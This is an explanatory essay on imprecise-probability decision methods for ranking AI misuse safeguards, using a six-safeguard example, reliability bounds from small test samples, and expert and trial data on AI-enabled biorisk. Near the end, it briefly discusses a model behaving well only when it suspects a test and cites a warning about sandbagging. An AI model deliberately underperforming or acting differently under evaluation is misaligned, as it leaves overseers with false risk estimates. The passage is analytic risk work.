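# Imprecise probabilities and incomparable AI safeguards

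## What it means for one safeguard to be neither better nor worse than another

Imprecise probability represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions when the evidence is too thin to single out one. Anyone who reasons this way will find some pairs of options where neither is better than the other and the two are not equally good. This matters when choosing between AI safeguards, which are measures meant to reduce the chance or size of harm from an AI system. The best safeguard often depends on who will attack the system, and few people could defend exact probabilities for the possible attackers.

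Developers preparing a release, auditors reviewing one and regulators deciding what to require all face such choices. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a survey from a research nonprofit, covers five practices already in use: filtering the data that a model learns from, further training after that, monitoring, control over who gets access, and evaluations before deployment. Developers usually combine several, so that one may hold where another fails. They have reason to, since in tests cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. But budgets are limited, so someone has to decide which safeguard to fund next.

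### Six safeguards and one unknown

Suppose a developer can afford one more safeguard for the coming year and has six candidates that would cost the same. The developer does not know whether that year's serious attackers will be mostly untrained users or mostly skilled groups. Let p be the probability that they are mostly untrained, so 1 − p is the probability that they are mostly skilled.

The *net benefit* of a safeguard is the harm it prevents minus its cost, both measured in the same unit. If a stronger content filter costs 1 unit and prevents 5 units of harm from untrained users, its net benefit against them is 5 − 1 = 4. If it prevents only 1 unit of harm from skilled groups, its net benefit against them is 1 − 1 = 0.

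A safeguard's *expected net benefit* is the average of its net benefit in the two cases, weighted by the probability of each case. At p = 0.50, the filter's expected net benefit is 0.50 × 4 + 0.50 × 0 = 2.

The *credal set* contains every probability distribution that the evidence does not rule out. Suppose the developer's evidence supports only the claim that p lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The set then includes the distribution with p = 0.60, which gives the skilled groups 0.40, but not the one with p = 0.75.

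The *lower expectation* and *upper expectation* of a safeguard are its smallest and largest expected net benefit over the credal set. For the filter they are 0.28 × 4 = 1.12 and 0.70 × 4 = 2.80. Expected net benefit is a straight line in p, so the extremes always fall at the two ends of the range and nobody has to check the values between. Here are the results for all six:

| Safeguard | Net benefit, untrained | Net benefit, skilled | Expected net benefit | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
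|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger content filter | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2. Protection of model weights | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3. Account monitoring | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4. Identity checks | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5. Screening of synthetic DNA orders | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6. Blocking whole subject areas | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

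The net benefits and the range for p come from Troffaes (2007), *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, where they apply to six bets on a coin toss. The safeguard labels are illustrative, and nobody has measured account monitoring at 3 units or identity checks at 0.5, but the labels fit the numbers well enough to make them easier to remember. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. A skilled group that steals them can run the model without the developer's controls, while an untrained user is unlikely to try. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders from any customer, and the example gives that safeguard the same value in both cases. Blocking whole subject areas stops slightly more amateurs than a filter does, but it also turns away legitimate users, and against skilled groups it does more harm than good.

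The arithmetic assumes that the choice of safeguard does not change p, a condition that Troffaes calls act-state independence. This is a safe assumption for a coin, but attackers can react to a safeguard. A well-publicised filter might drive off untrained users, and then p would be lower with the filter than without it. The six-safeguard example sets this possibility aside, but people making a real decision may have to account for it.

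If the developer knew p, it could rank the six safeguards by expected net benefit under that one distribution, which gives a *point ranking*, and take the top one. Within the range, protection of model weights ranks first when p is below 0.40, account monitoring when p is between 0.40 and two thirds, and the content filter above that. Between p = 0.28 and p = 0.70, protection of model weights falls from first place to last, and the filter rises from fifth to first. Close to a boundary, the top two safeguards have nearly equal expected net benefit. For example, protection of model weights leads account monitoring by 2.44 to 2.39 at p = 0.39 and trails it by 2.36 to 2.41 at p = 0.41. An analyst who insists on one value of p is therefore, in effect, also choosing the safeguard.

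Setting p = 0.50 because nothing clearly favours either kind of attacker applies the principle of indifference, to which the economist John Maynard Keynes objected in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). If one has no evidence about a book's colour, the principle gives "this book is red" a probability of one half, but it gives "this book is black" and "this book is blue" the same probability, and three exclusive alternatives cannot each have a probability of one half. The attackers raise a similar problem, because the safeguard that ranks first can change depending only on how someone sorts them. Dividing them into untrained users and skilled groups makes p one half, which puts account monitoring first with 2.50. Dividing the skilled groups again into criminal gangs and state agencies, and treating the three categories alike, makes p one third, which puts protection of model weights first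 with about 2.67.

### Incomparable or equally good

When a credal set replaces a single distribution, one safeguard is *better* than another if its expected net benefit is higher under every distribution in the set. The content filter is better than blocking whole subject areas because its expected net benefit is higher by 0.3 − 0.4p, which falls from about 0.19 at the lowest p in the range to 0.02 at the highest. The two safeguards' ranges of expected net benefit overlap almost completely, so safeguards with overlapping ranges can still be comparable.

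Neither the filter nor protection of model weights is better than the other, because their order depends on p. At p = 0.28, the filter is worth 1.12 and protection of weights 2.88; at p = 0.70, the filter is worth 2.80 and protection of weights 1.20. The six safeguards form fifteen pairs, and in thirteen of them the order reverses somewhere between p = 0.28 and p = 0.70.

Such a pair differs from a tie, which is a definite judgement that the two safeguards are equally good, though the difference may not matter for some purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who says that a person who is indifferent between two things has determined that they are equally preferable, while a person who is undecided has not.

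The *small-improvement test* distinguishes equally good options from incomparable ones. If two options are equally good, any improvement to one, however slight, makes it better than the other. So if a slight improvement to one does not make it better than the other, they were not equally good.

Suppose the filter is improved so that its net benefit rises by 0.1 in both cases, to 4.1 against untrained users and 0.1 against skilled groups. If the developer had been certain that p was 0.50, the original filter and protection of weights would have tied at 2.00, and the improvement would have put the filter ahead, 2.10 to 2.00. Over the whole credal set, the improvement only lowers the value of p above which the filter has the higher expected net benefit, from 0.50 to 0.4875. Below that value, protection of weights is still ahead, by as much as 2.88 to 1.22 at the low end. The improved filter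 is better than the old filter under every distribution but is still not better than protection of weights. The two original safeguards were therefore not equally good, and since neither was better, they were *incomparable*.

The two safeguards remain incomparable only if the improvement is small. At p = 0.28 the filter trails by 1.76, so adding more than that to its payoff in both cases would put it ahead throughout the range. How large an improvement is needed to end the incomparability depends on the credal set and the payoffs.

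Some economists and psychologists would reply that the distinction between indifference and incomparability makes no practical difference. A developer with one budget must pick something, and the pick reveals which safeguard the developer weakly prefers (regards as at least as good as the other). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that indifference and incomparability do lead to different behaviour over more than one choice. If someone slightly improves one safeguard, an indifferent developer will switch to it, while a developer for whom the two are incomparable may reasonably ignore the improvement. A single pick is poor evidence of a ranking, because the developer would have had to pick something even without one.

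There is also a dispute about the word "incomparable". Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, uses a small-improvement argument to argue that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls this fourth relation "on a par". A reader who accepts parity may want to use that term for some of the pairs called incomparable here. Either way, neither safeguard does better throughout the range, and a small bonus does not change that.

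### Missing evidence and conflicting values

The best-known illustration of the small-improvement test is Joseph Raz's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. The example does not depend on probability, because the person may know exactly how both careers would go and still lack a settled way to weigh one kind of good life against the other.

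*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls these two sources indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. In the first, a person has one scale of value and a set of probability distributions; in the second, one probability distribution and a set of value scales. Both can arise when comparing safeguards. Even if the developer learned that p was exactly 0.50, two board members could still disagree about blocking whole subject areas, and better intelligence about attackers would not help them agree, because one considers biology students' lost access a serious loss and the other gives it almost no weight.

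Incomparability here comes from missing evidence, rather than from disagreement over values. The six-safeguard example puts every cost and every avoided harm into one common unit, which treats any disagreement over values as already settled. That is a considerable simplification, and a board that has not had that argument should not read the table as if it had. The distinction matters because the two problems call for different remedies, and missing evidence is at least something a study might supply.

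Some experiments support the idea that missing evidence can have this effect on real people. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed decision tasks in which certain patterns of choice fit a person who holds several probabilities for one event, but do not fit models in which people can rank every option. They report evidence of this kind of incomplete preference. Other experiments point more towards unsettled tastes, so hesitation about a safeguard may not always come from uncertainty about the facts.

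### Where the idea came from

In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes maintained that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, and he explained this by an analogy with likeness. A book bound in red morocco resembles both one in blue morocco and one in red calfskin, but there may be no answer to which resemblance is closer. On this view, probabilities lie along several different paths from impossibility to certainty, and only those on the same path can be ordered. The statistician I. J. Good brought the idea closer to practice. The philosopher Levi credits Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952) as one of the early works to explore upper and lower probabilities. Good later wrote that most subjective probabilities belong "only to some interval of values", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* records.

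*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gave the example that made the subject famous. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100. Many of the same people would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. A credal set can accommodate both. The bet on red has an expected value of $33.33, while the bet on black has one anywhere from $0 to $66.67. In the second pair, "black or yellow" has an expected value of $66.67, while "red or yellow" has one anywhere from $33.33 to $100. Both times, these people choose the bet whose expected value they know. Ellsberg thought that they were acting conservatively,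 as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than they actually estimated. This interpretation has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in 2009 that people may simply suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged the odds, and some experiments find the pattern less often than one would expect from its fame.

Isaac Levi pressed the question of what a set of probabilities represents, beginning with *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). A person might have one exact probability but be unable to measure it, or the evidence might not warrant one exact probability. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) calls the first case imprecision and the second indeterminacy, and complains that defenders of single probabilities keep treating the second as the first. If p has one correct value that the developer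 cannot determine, then a correct point ranking also exists, but the developer does not know it. If the evidence leaves p indeterminate, there is no hidden ranking to find, and "incomparable" is the right description. Levi used Ellsberg's urn to argue for indeterminacy. Someone with an exact probability, however poorly they knew it, should use it for both choices, but people who bet on red and then on "black or yellow" cannot be using the same probability for both.

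Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) combined these ideas into a full theory of statistics, and the field's name comes largely from that book. Walley interpreted the lower expectation as the highest price a person is ready to pay for an uncertain gain. On that reading, the developer would pay up to 1.12 units for the content filter's uncertain benefits and, if they already had them, would sell them for anything above 2.80. Given the evidence, the developer is not committed to buying or selling at prices in between.

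## How to turn evidence about safeguards into a set of probabilities

In the six-safeguard example, we assumed that p lies between 0.28 and 0.70, but a real developer has to derive this range from evidence. The analyst must first define the unknowns so that they do not depend on which safeguard is chosen, and then collect bounds on their probabilities from tests, past attacks, experts and rival models. The credal set contains every distribution that satisfies all the bounds, and the analyst must check that it is not empty.

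### States that the choice leaves alone

A *state* is one way the unknown facts could turn out, described in enough detail to determine the net benefit of every safeguard. The example has two states, one in which the coming year's serious attackers are mostly untrained and one in which they are mostly skilled. Using the same p for all six safeguards assumes act-state independence, which here means that buying a safeguard does not change who attacks.

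Suppose that p is 0.70 without the filter but 0.50 with it, because many untrained users, the people the filter stops best, move to another company's model and do their harm there. At p = 0.70, the filter appears to be worth 2.80, more than account monitoring at 2.70. Its actual value would be 2.00, because p falls to 0.50 once the filter is in place.

Attackers and defenders also constantly adapt to one another, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes. Its example is the ransomware group Clop, which used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them and now increasingly just steals them. Similarly, a skilled group that meets a content filter may stop using the product and try to steal the model's weights. If the analyst defines the states as "attackers come through the product" and "attackers steal the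 weights", the filter makes theft more likely and protecting the weights makes it less likely, so no single probability of theft is right for both safeguards.

The remedy is to define the states by a trait attackers already have, such as their skill, and to count their reactions to safeguards as part of the consequences. For example, the filter's net benefit of 0 against skilled groups can reflect the fact that they mostly find another way in. If the analyst is unsure how attackers would react, the state can include a conditional, such as "skilled, and would turn to theft if they met a filter", which is true or false before anyone chooses a safeguard. But two levels of skill, with two possible reactions to each of six safeguards, make 128 states, so an analyst will usually keep only the reactions that could change the ranking.

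Even detailed risk models can leave out some of a safeguard's effects. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. The paper acknowledges that it does not model how the number of attackers depends on the chance of success, although more people would probably try if attacks worked more often. If so, a safeguard that makes attacks harder also discourages some of them, and a model that ignores this understates the safeguard's benefit.

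### Bounds from small samples

Suppose testers try 200 times to get past a safeguard and never succeed. The safeguard could still fail. To estimate the probability of failure, a Bayesian analyst would use the test results to update a *prior*, a probability distribution held before seeing the data. The estimate then depends partly on the prior, for which there may be no evidence.

Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* uses a whole set of priors instead. In effect, it adds s imaginary trials whose results nobody knows. The lower bound assumes that none of the imaginary trials failed, and the upper bound assumes that all of them did. After k failures in n real trials, the probability that the next trial fails therefore lies between

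k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

With k = 0, n = 200 and s = 2, the range runs from 0/202 to 2/202, or from 0 to about 1%. Before any trials it runs from 0 to 100%, and after 2,000 trials without a failure its upper end would be about 0.1%. The value of s is a convention, usually 1 or 2. With s = 1, the upper end after 200 trials without a failure would be about 0.5%.

This range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. It is not a confidence interval, because it doesn't separately account for chance variation in the sample. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives a classical bound for the same kind of data: after n clean trials, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. For 200 trials the bound is about 1.5%, and a bound below 1% requires 299. The range and the bound both assume that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks that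 the safeguard will face, and 200 variations of one trick would meet neither condition.

The developer in the example could have obtained its range for p from records of past attacks. Imagine 48 comparable cases, each covering one product for one year. Investigators found that the serious attackers were mostly untrained in 14 cases and mostly skilled in 15, and they could not tell in the other 19. The formula gives a lower bound for p of 14/50 = 0.28 if all 19 unclear cases involved mostly skilled attackers, and an upper bound of (33 + 2)/50 = 0.70 if they all involved mostly untrained ones. Nearly all of the range's width comes from these 19 cases, so another hundred records of the same quality would hardly narrow it.

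Dropping the unclear cases would assume that they are like the clear ones, which is doubtful if skilled groups are better at hiding who they are. The remaining 29 cases would put p between 14/31 and 16/31, or about 0.45 and 0.52. Account monitoring ranks first throughout that range, but this ranking would depend on that assumption.

### Bounds from partial beliefs about reliability

Engineers often know something about a safeguard before they test it, but not enough to justify a full prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed for safety-critical software, requires only the beliefs they can support. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that these partial beliefs define a credal set of priors. The assessor updates every prior in the set and reports the least favourable result.

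In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the assessor's main input is a single number, the confidence before road testing that the failure rate already meets a target. For a safeguard, design reviews might make engineers 90% confident that at most 1 attack in 1,000 gets through, while they have no view on how to spread the other 10% over higher failure rates. They then see 200 attacks, all of which fail, and want to know how confident they can be that at most 1 attack in 100 gets through.

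The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 100. The probability of 200 clean trials is 0.999^200, or about 0.819, at the lower failure rate and 0.99^200, or about 0.134, at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the engineers' confidence is at least

(0.9 × 0.819) / (0.9 × 0.819 + 0.1 × 0.134) ≈ 0.98.

The guaranteed confidence in the original target of 1 in 1,000 stays at 90% after the same tests. The other 10% of the probability might lie just above that target, where 200 clean trials are almost as likely as they are at the target itself.

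Salako and Muhammad's results show that the shape of an unsupported prior can account for most of the apparent evidence for a claim. Under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for a probability of about 99% that software will handle the next 46 demands correctly. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probability that this prior gives to each of three intervals and let the prior take any shape within them. For this claim and two similar ones, the assessor needed between about 39,000 and 52,000 demands without a failure.

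Too few stated beliefs can also make testing useless. If the assessor specifies only two intervals and the software fails even once, the guaranteed probability of future success is zero, however many other tests succeed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be dependent and prior evidence is weak, more tests without failures can lower the assessor's conservative confidence, because a long series of successes is also what one would expect from tests that merely repeat one another. The test records may also be wrong, for instance when an AI model grades the attacks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives conservative bounds for cases where the assessor is unsure which failures occurred.

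These methods report only the worst case in the range, which is reasonable for deciding whether to accept one system. An analyst comparing two safeguards should not subtract one worst case from the other, because the two may come from different priors. The analyst should instead find the smallest and largest difference between the safeguards when both are evaluated under the same prior.

### Bounds from experts and rival studies

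Bounds on the probability of an AI-enabled epidemic have to come largely from judgement, because there is no record of past cases to count. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record, for the annual probability, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when they were asked to assume that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies adopted measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and that the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

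The 0.4% is for both safeguards together, which is little help to someone who can adopt only one. Assuming that neither ever increases the risk, each on its own might remove anything from none to all of the 0.85 percentage points, so either could be the better one. Building a credal set also requires the experts' individual answers, or at least their spread, which a median hides. The study's summary charts a 95% confidence interval for the median expert's forecast, but such an interval shrinks as researchers question more experts, even if the experts disagree just as much.

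The institute's next survey, published in 2026, gives that spread. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

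An analyst can sometimes rank safeguards without settling on a single probability. If people disagree only about the total number of attacks, their estimates of the harm prevented differ by the same factor for every safeguard. They will then rank safeguards that cost the same in the same order, and can disagree only about whether any of them is worth buying. Disagreement about who the attackers are or how they attack can change the order, so an analyst with limited time should first look for bounds on how common each type of attacker and method is.

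The 2026 survey accompanied a randomised trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The median forecasts had been 27% with AI and 12% without it.

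The trial had so few successes that its results are consistent with a wide range of effects. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting that effect. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

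The trial also shows why the imprecise Dirichlet model cannot replace a confidence interval. With s = 2, the model gives success rates of 5.1% to 7.6% with AI and 6.4% to 9.0% without. An analyst who took those ranges as the full uncertainty would conclude that AI raised the success rate by at most a fifth, but the trial's own interval includes the possibility that AI more than doubled it.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the results of the trial and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers covered a much narrower range. This narrowing justifies a smaller credal set only to the extent that it came from the evidence, and because the forecasters saw the results and the other forecasts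 together, nobody can tell how much came from the evidence and how much from people moving towards the group.

Even keeping only the most accurate forecasters would leave a wide range of risk estimates. Superforecasters came closest to the trial's results, and their median predictions were 16% with AI and 8% without, compared with 40% and 30% for the virologists. But among the 15 respondents who predicted the trial best, the middle half of the initial risk estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

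Models have advanced a great deal since the trial, which used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial's lower bound on how much AI helps novices may still be usable, but its upper bound applies to models weaker than today's. If a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters may also be slow to foresee progress in AI. Most participants in the 2025 study thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that o3 could already do so. The experts had linked that achievement to an annual epidemic risk of 1.5%.

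Studies sometimes disagree because they measure different things. The participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) worked only at computers. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did coding and longer tasks. Success on these tasks may not carry over to a laboratory. An analyst with evidence from both settings could keep two models, one in which success largely carries over and one in which it mostly does not, and calculate each safeguard's expected net benefit under both.

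When sources give different ranges for the same quantity, the analyst can keep either the overlap or the full span. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a 0.15% annual probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The model multiplies the number of people with the relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try and the chance that an attack spreads. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 0.1%, with a range from 0.01% to 1%. Keeping only the overlap, 0.02% to 1%, would be justified if both ranges were certain to contain the right answer. A 90% range may not contain it, so keeping the full span, 0.01% to 1.4%, is safer, though even that excludes values to which both sources give some probability. The estimates differ more if AI can coach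 people through laboratory work and attack planning. Righetti's rises to 1.0%, with an upper end of 13%, and the reviewers' rises to 0.6%, with an upper end of 3.3%.

### Risk models and linked quantities

A team led by SaferAI, a research organisation, wrote the two December 2025 papers on misuse risk. The team breaks an attack into steps and asks experts for a best guess at each number, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. It then fits a distribution to each answer, repeatedly draws random values from these distributions, and runs each draw through all the steps to produce one distribution for the annual harm. The team considered imprecise probabilities, which it says represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly, but chose a Bayesian network, partly because calculations with imprecise probabilities can be demanding.

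In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues apply the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of them, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. To cover all nine kinds of attack, the team also had a language model play five different experts. For ransomware, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk from AI were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts' estimates also became more uncertain for more capable AI. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

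This method suits a credal set because each random draw takes all its values from a single expert, which keeps that expert's beliefs together. The team pools the draws from all nine experts, but an analyst could instead keep them separate and calculate a safeguard's expected net benefit for each expert. The lowest and highest results would be the lower and upper expectations of net benefit over a set of nine distributions. This would take almost no extra computation and would show the experts' disagreements, though nine volunteers from 43 people invited may still share the same blind spots.

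Some unknowns are amounts, such as the number of serious attacks in a year. A *probability box*, or p-box, sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an amount is at or below each possible value. For example, an analyst might put the probability of at most five attacks between 0.3 and 0.6, and the probability of at most 20 between 0.8 and 0.95. The p-box contains every distribution that satisfies these bounds.

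A p-box describes one quantity on its own, and treating linked quantities separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose there is an equal chance of 10 attacks, of which 10% succeed, or 100 attacks, of which 40% succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is (1 + 40)/2 = 20.5. Multiplying the average number of attacks, 55, by the average success rate, 25%, gives only 13.75.

Layers of protection raise the same difficulty. If one safeguard fails against 10% of attacks and another against 20%, both would fail against 2% if their failures were independent. But as *R-BED* notes, the two failure rates alone show only that the joint rate is between 0 and 10%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that if two failures tend to occur together, assuming independence understates how often both happen. An attack that fools one filter may well fool another trained on similar data, so 2%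 would be a poor upper bound.

The six safeguards in the example are also linked, because they face the same attackers. The analyst should therefore report the set of values for p along with the net benefits in each state. Readers could not tell from the separate ranges alone that, for instance, the filter is better than blocking whole subject areas.

### Checking that the bounds are consistent

With two states, the set is simple to form. The 48 past cases give lower bounds of 14/50 = 0.28 for the probability of "mostly untrained" and 15/50 = 0.30 for that of "mostly skilled". So p, the probability of "mostly untrained", is at least 0.28 and at most 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

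Bounds from different sources can contradict each other. Suppose one team puts the probability that attackers are mostly untrained at 0.55 or more, while another puts the probability that they are mostly skilled at 0.50 or more. No distribution satisfies both bounds, because the two probabilities would add up to at least 1.05. On Walley's interpretation, a developer who accepted both would pay 0.55 for a ticket worth 1 if the attackers are mostly untrained, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if they are mostly skilled. Exactly one ticket would pay out, so the developer would spend 1.05 to receive 1, a *sure loss* of 0.05 whoever attacks.

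To avoid a sure loss, the lower bounds on the states' probabilities must add up to no more than 1, and the upper bounds to at least 1. Checking more complicated bounds, such as those on combinations of states, usually takes a computer, which can use linear programming to search for a distribution that satisfies them all. If none exists, at least one source was too confident. Compromising between the conflicting bounds would hide that, so the analyst should go back to the sources to find out which bound to loosen.

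A bound can also be looser than the others imply. Suppose someone adds that the probability of mostly skilled attackers is at most 0.80. This is consistent with the other bounds, but the lower bound of 0.28 on p already limits that probability to 0.72, so the analyst should use 0.72. Consistency does not show that the bounds are right, because a range from 0.49 to 0.51 would also be consistent even if no evidence supported it.

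### How the set can mislead

A set that is too narrow can bring back the false precision it was meant to avoid. Even small errors in the bounds can change how safeguards compare. In the example, raising the lower bound on p from 0.28 to 0.29 would make account monitoring better than identity checks under every remaining distribution. If the bound were lowered to 0.25, screening of synthetic DNA orders would no longer be better than identity checks. Evidence as rough as 48 partly classified cases cannot support such fine distinctions, so conclusions that depend on them deserve little confidence.

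If the analysis allowed every value of p from 0 to 1, it would exclude nothing, because the six safeguards' order at p = 0 is exactly the reverse of their order at p = 1, which makes all fifteen pairs incomparable. Even adding a single expert's estimate of 0.90 would mean that the filter was no longer better than blocking whole subject areas, since blocking is ahead when p is above 0.75. Analysts should therefore set the requirements for including an estimate before they see the answers, or they may drop whichever opinions are inconvenient. They could, for instance, require a written argument that other experts have had the chance to challenge.

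Averaging can hide disagreement that matters. Suppose one expert puts p at 0.30 and would choose protection of model weights, while another puts it at 0.68 and would choose the filter. At their average, 0.49, account monitoring ranks first, though neither expert would choose it. The average may be a sensible compromise, but readers who saw only that number would not know it was one. Righetti's summary of the reviewers has a similar limitation, since it takes the median of their low estimates and the median of their high ones. The resulting range shows how uncertain a typical reviewer was, but gives little information about how far the reviewers disagreed.

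Test results can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model suspected a test in 192 of the 200 clean trials above. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the other eight trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The imprecise Dirichlet model then gives a failure rate between 0 and 20% (2/10), instead of between 0 and about 1%. This is an extreme case, because a model may suspect a test without behaving any differently, but we can't tell from the clean results alone whether its behaviour changed.

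In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, would lead analysts to underestimate risk in all their risk models at once. An analyst who suspects sandbagging should therefore widen every bound that relies on such tests, and allow for the possibility that these bounds are all wrong in the same direction.

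## Ruling out safeguards: interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility

An analyst with a single probability distribution would keep the safeguard with the highest expected net benefit and drop the rest, but an analyst with a credal set must first decide what justifies dropping a safeguard. In the six-safeguard example, interval dominance keeps five safeguards, maximality keeps four and E-admissibility keeps three. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still lists maximality and E-admissibility among the main candidate rules for acting on a credal set, along with Gamma-maximin, which ranks options by their worst case.

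In the formulas below, E_p(a) is the expected net benefit of safeguard a at a given value of p. For the content filter, it is 4p. "Every p" means every value in the credal set, here from 0.28 to 0.70.

### Interval dominance

Interval dominance rules out safeguard a if some other safeguard b satisfies

highest E_p(a) < lowest E_p(b).

The left side is a's upper expectation and the right side is b's lower expectation. If the condition holds, b's lowest expectation is higher than a's highest, so b has the higher expectation at every p.

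To apply interval dominance, the analyst only has to compare each safeguard's upper expectation with the highest lower expectation of any safeguard. In the example, that highest lower expectation is 2.35, for screening synthetic DNA orders. Interval dominance rules out identity checks, because their upper expectation is 2.30. The content filter (2.80), protection of model weights (2.88), account monitoring (2.70) and blocking whole subject areas (2.78) all have upper expectations above 2.35, so they remain, as does screening.

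Interval dominance uses only two numbers per option, so it is easy to apply. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to a language model's candidate answers. The model commits to an answer if the rule leaves only one candidate, and otherwise presents all that remain. The paper notes that maximality and E-admissibility need the full credal set. An auditor who receives a separate range for each safeguard, with no common p behind the ranges, can therefore use only interval dominance.

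The philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed a reverse version of this rule, which selects an option only if its lower expectation is at least as high as every other option's upper expectation. Bradley (2015) points out in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* that such a rule often selects nothing. It selects nothing here because four safeguards could turn out to be worth more than screening.

### Maximality

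Interval dominance can compare values that never occur together. It does not rule out blocking whole subject areas, because blocking could be worth as much as 2.78 and the filter, for example, could be worth as little as 1.12. But blocking is worth 2.78 only at p = 0.70, where the filter is worth 2.80, and the filter is worth 1.12 only at p = 0.28, where blocking is worth 0.93.

Maximality compares the two safeguards at the same p. It rules out safeguard a if some single safeguard b satisfies

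E_p(b) − E_p(a) > 0 at every p.

The filter's expectation exceeds blocking's by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is always at least 0.02, so maximality rules out blocking. Interval dominance instead compares the filter's lower expectation with blocking's upper expectation. The difference is 1.12 − 2.78 = −1.66, so this comparison does not rule out blocking.

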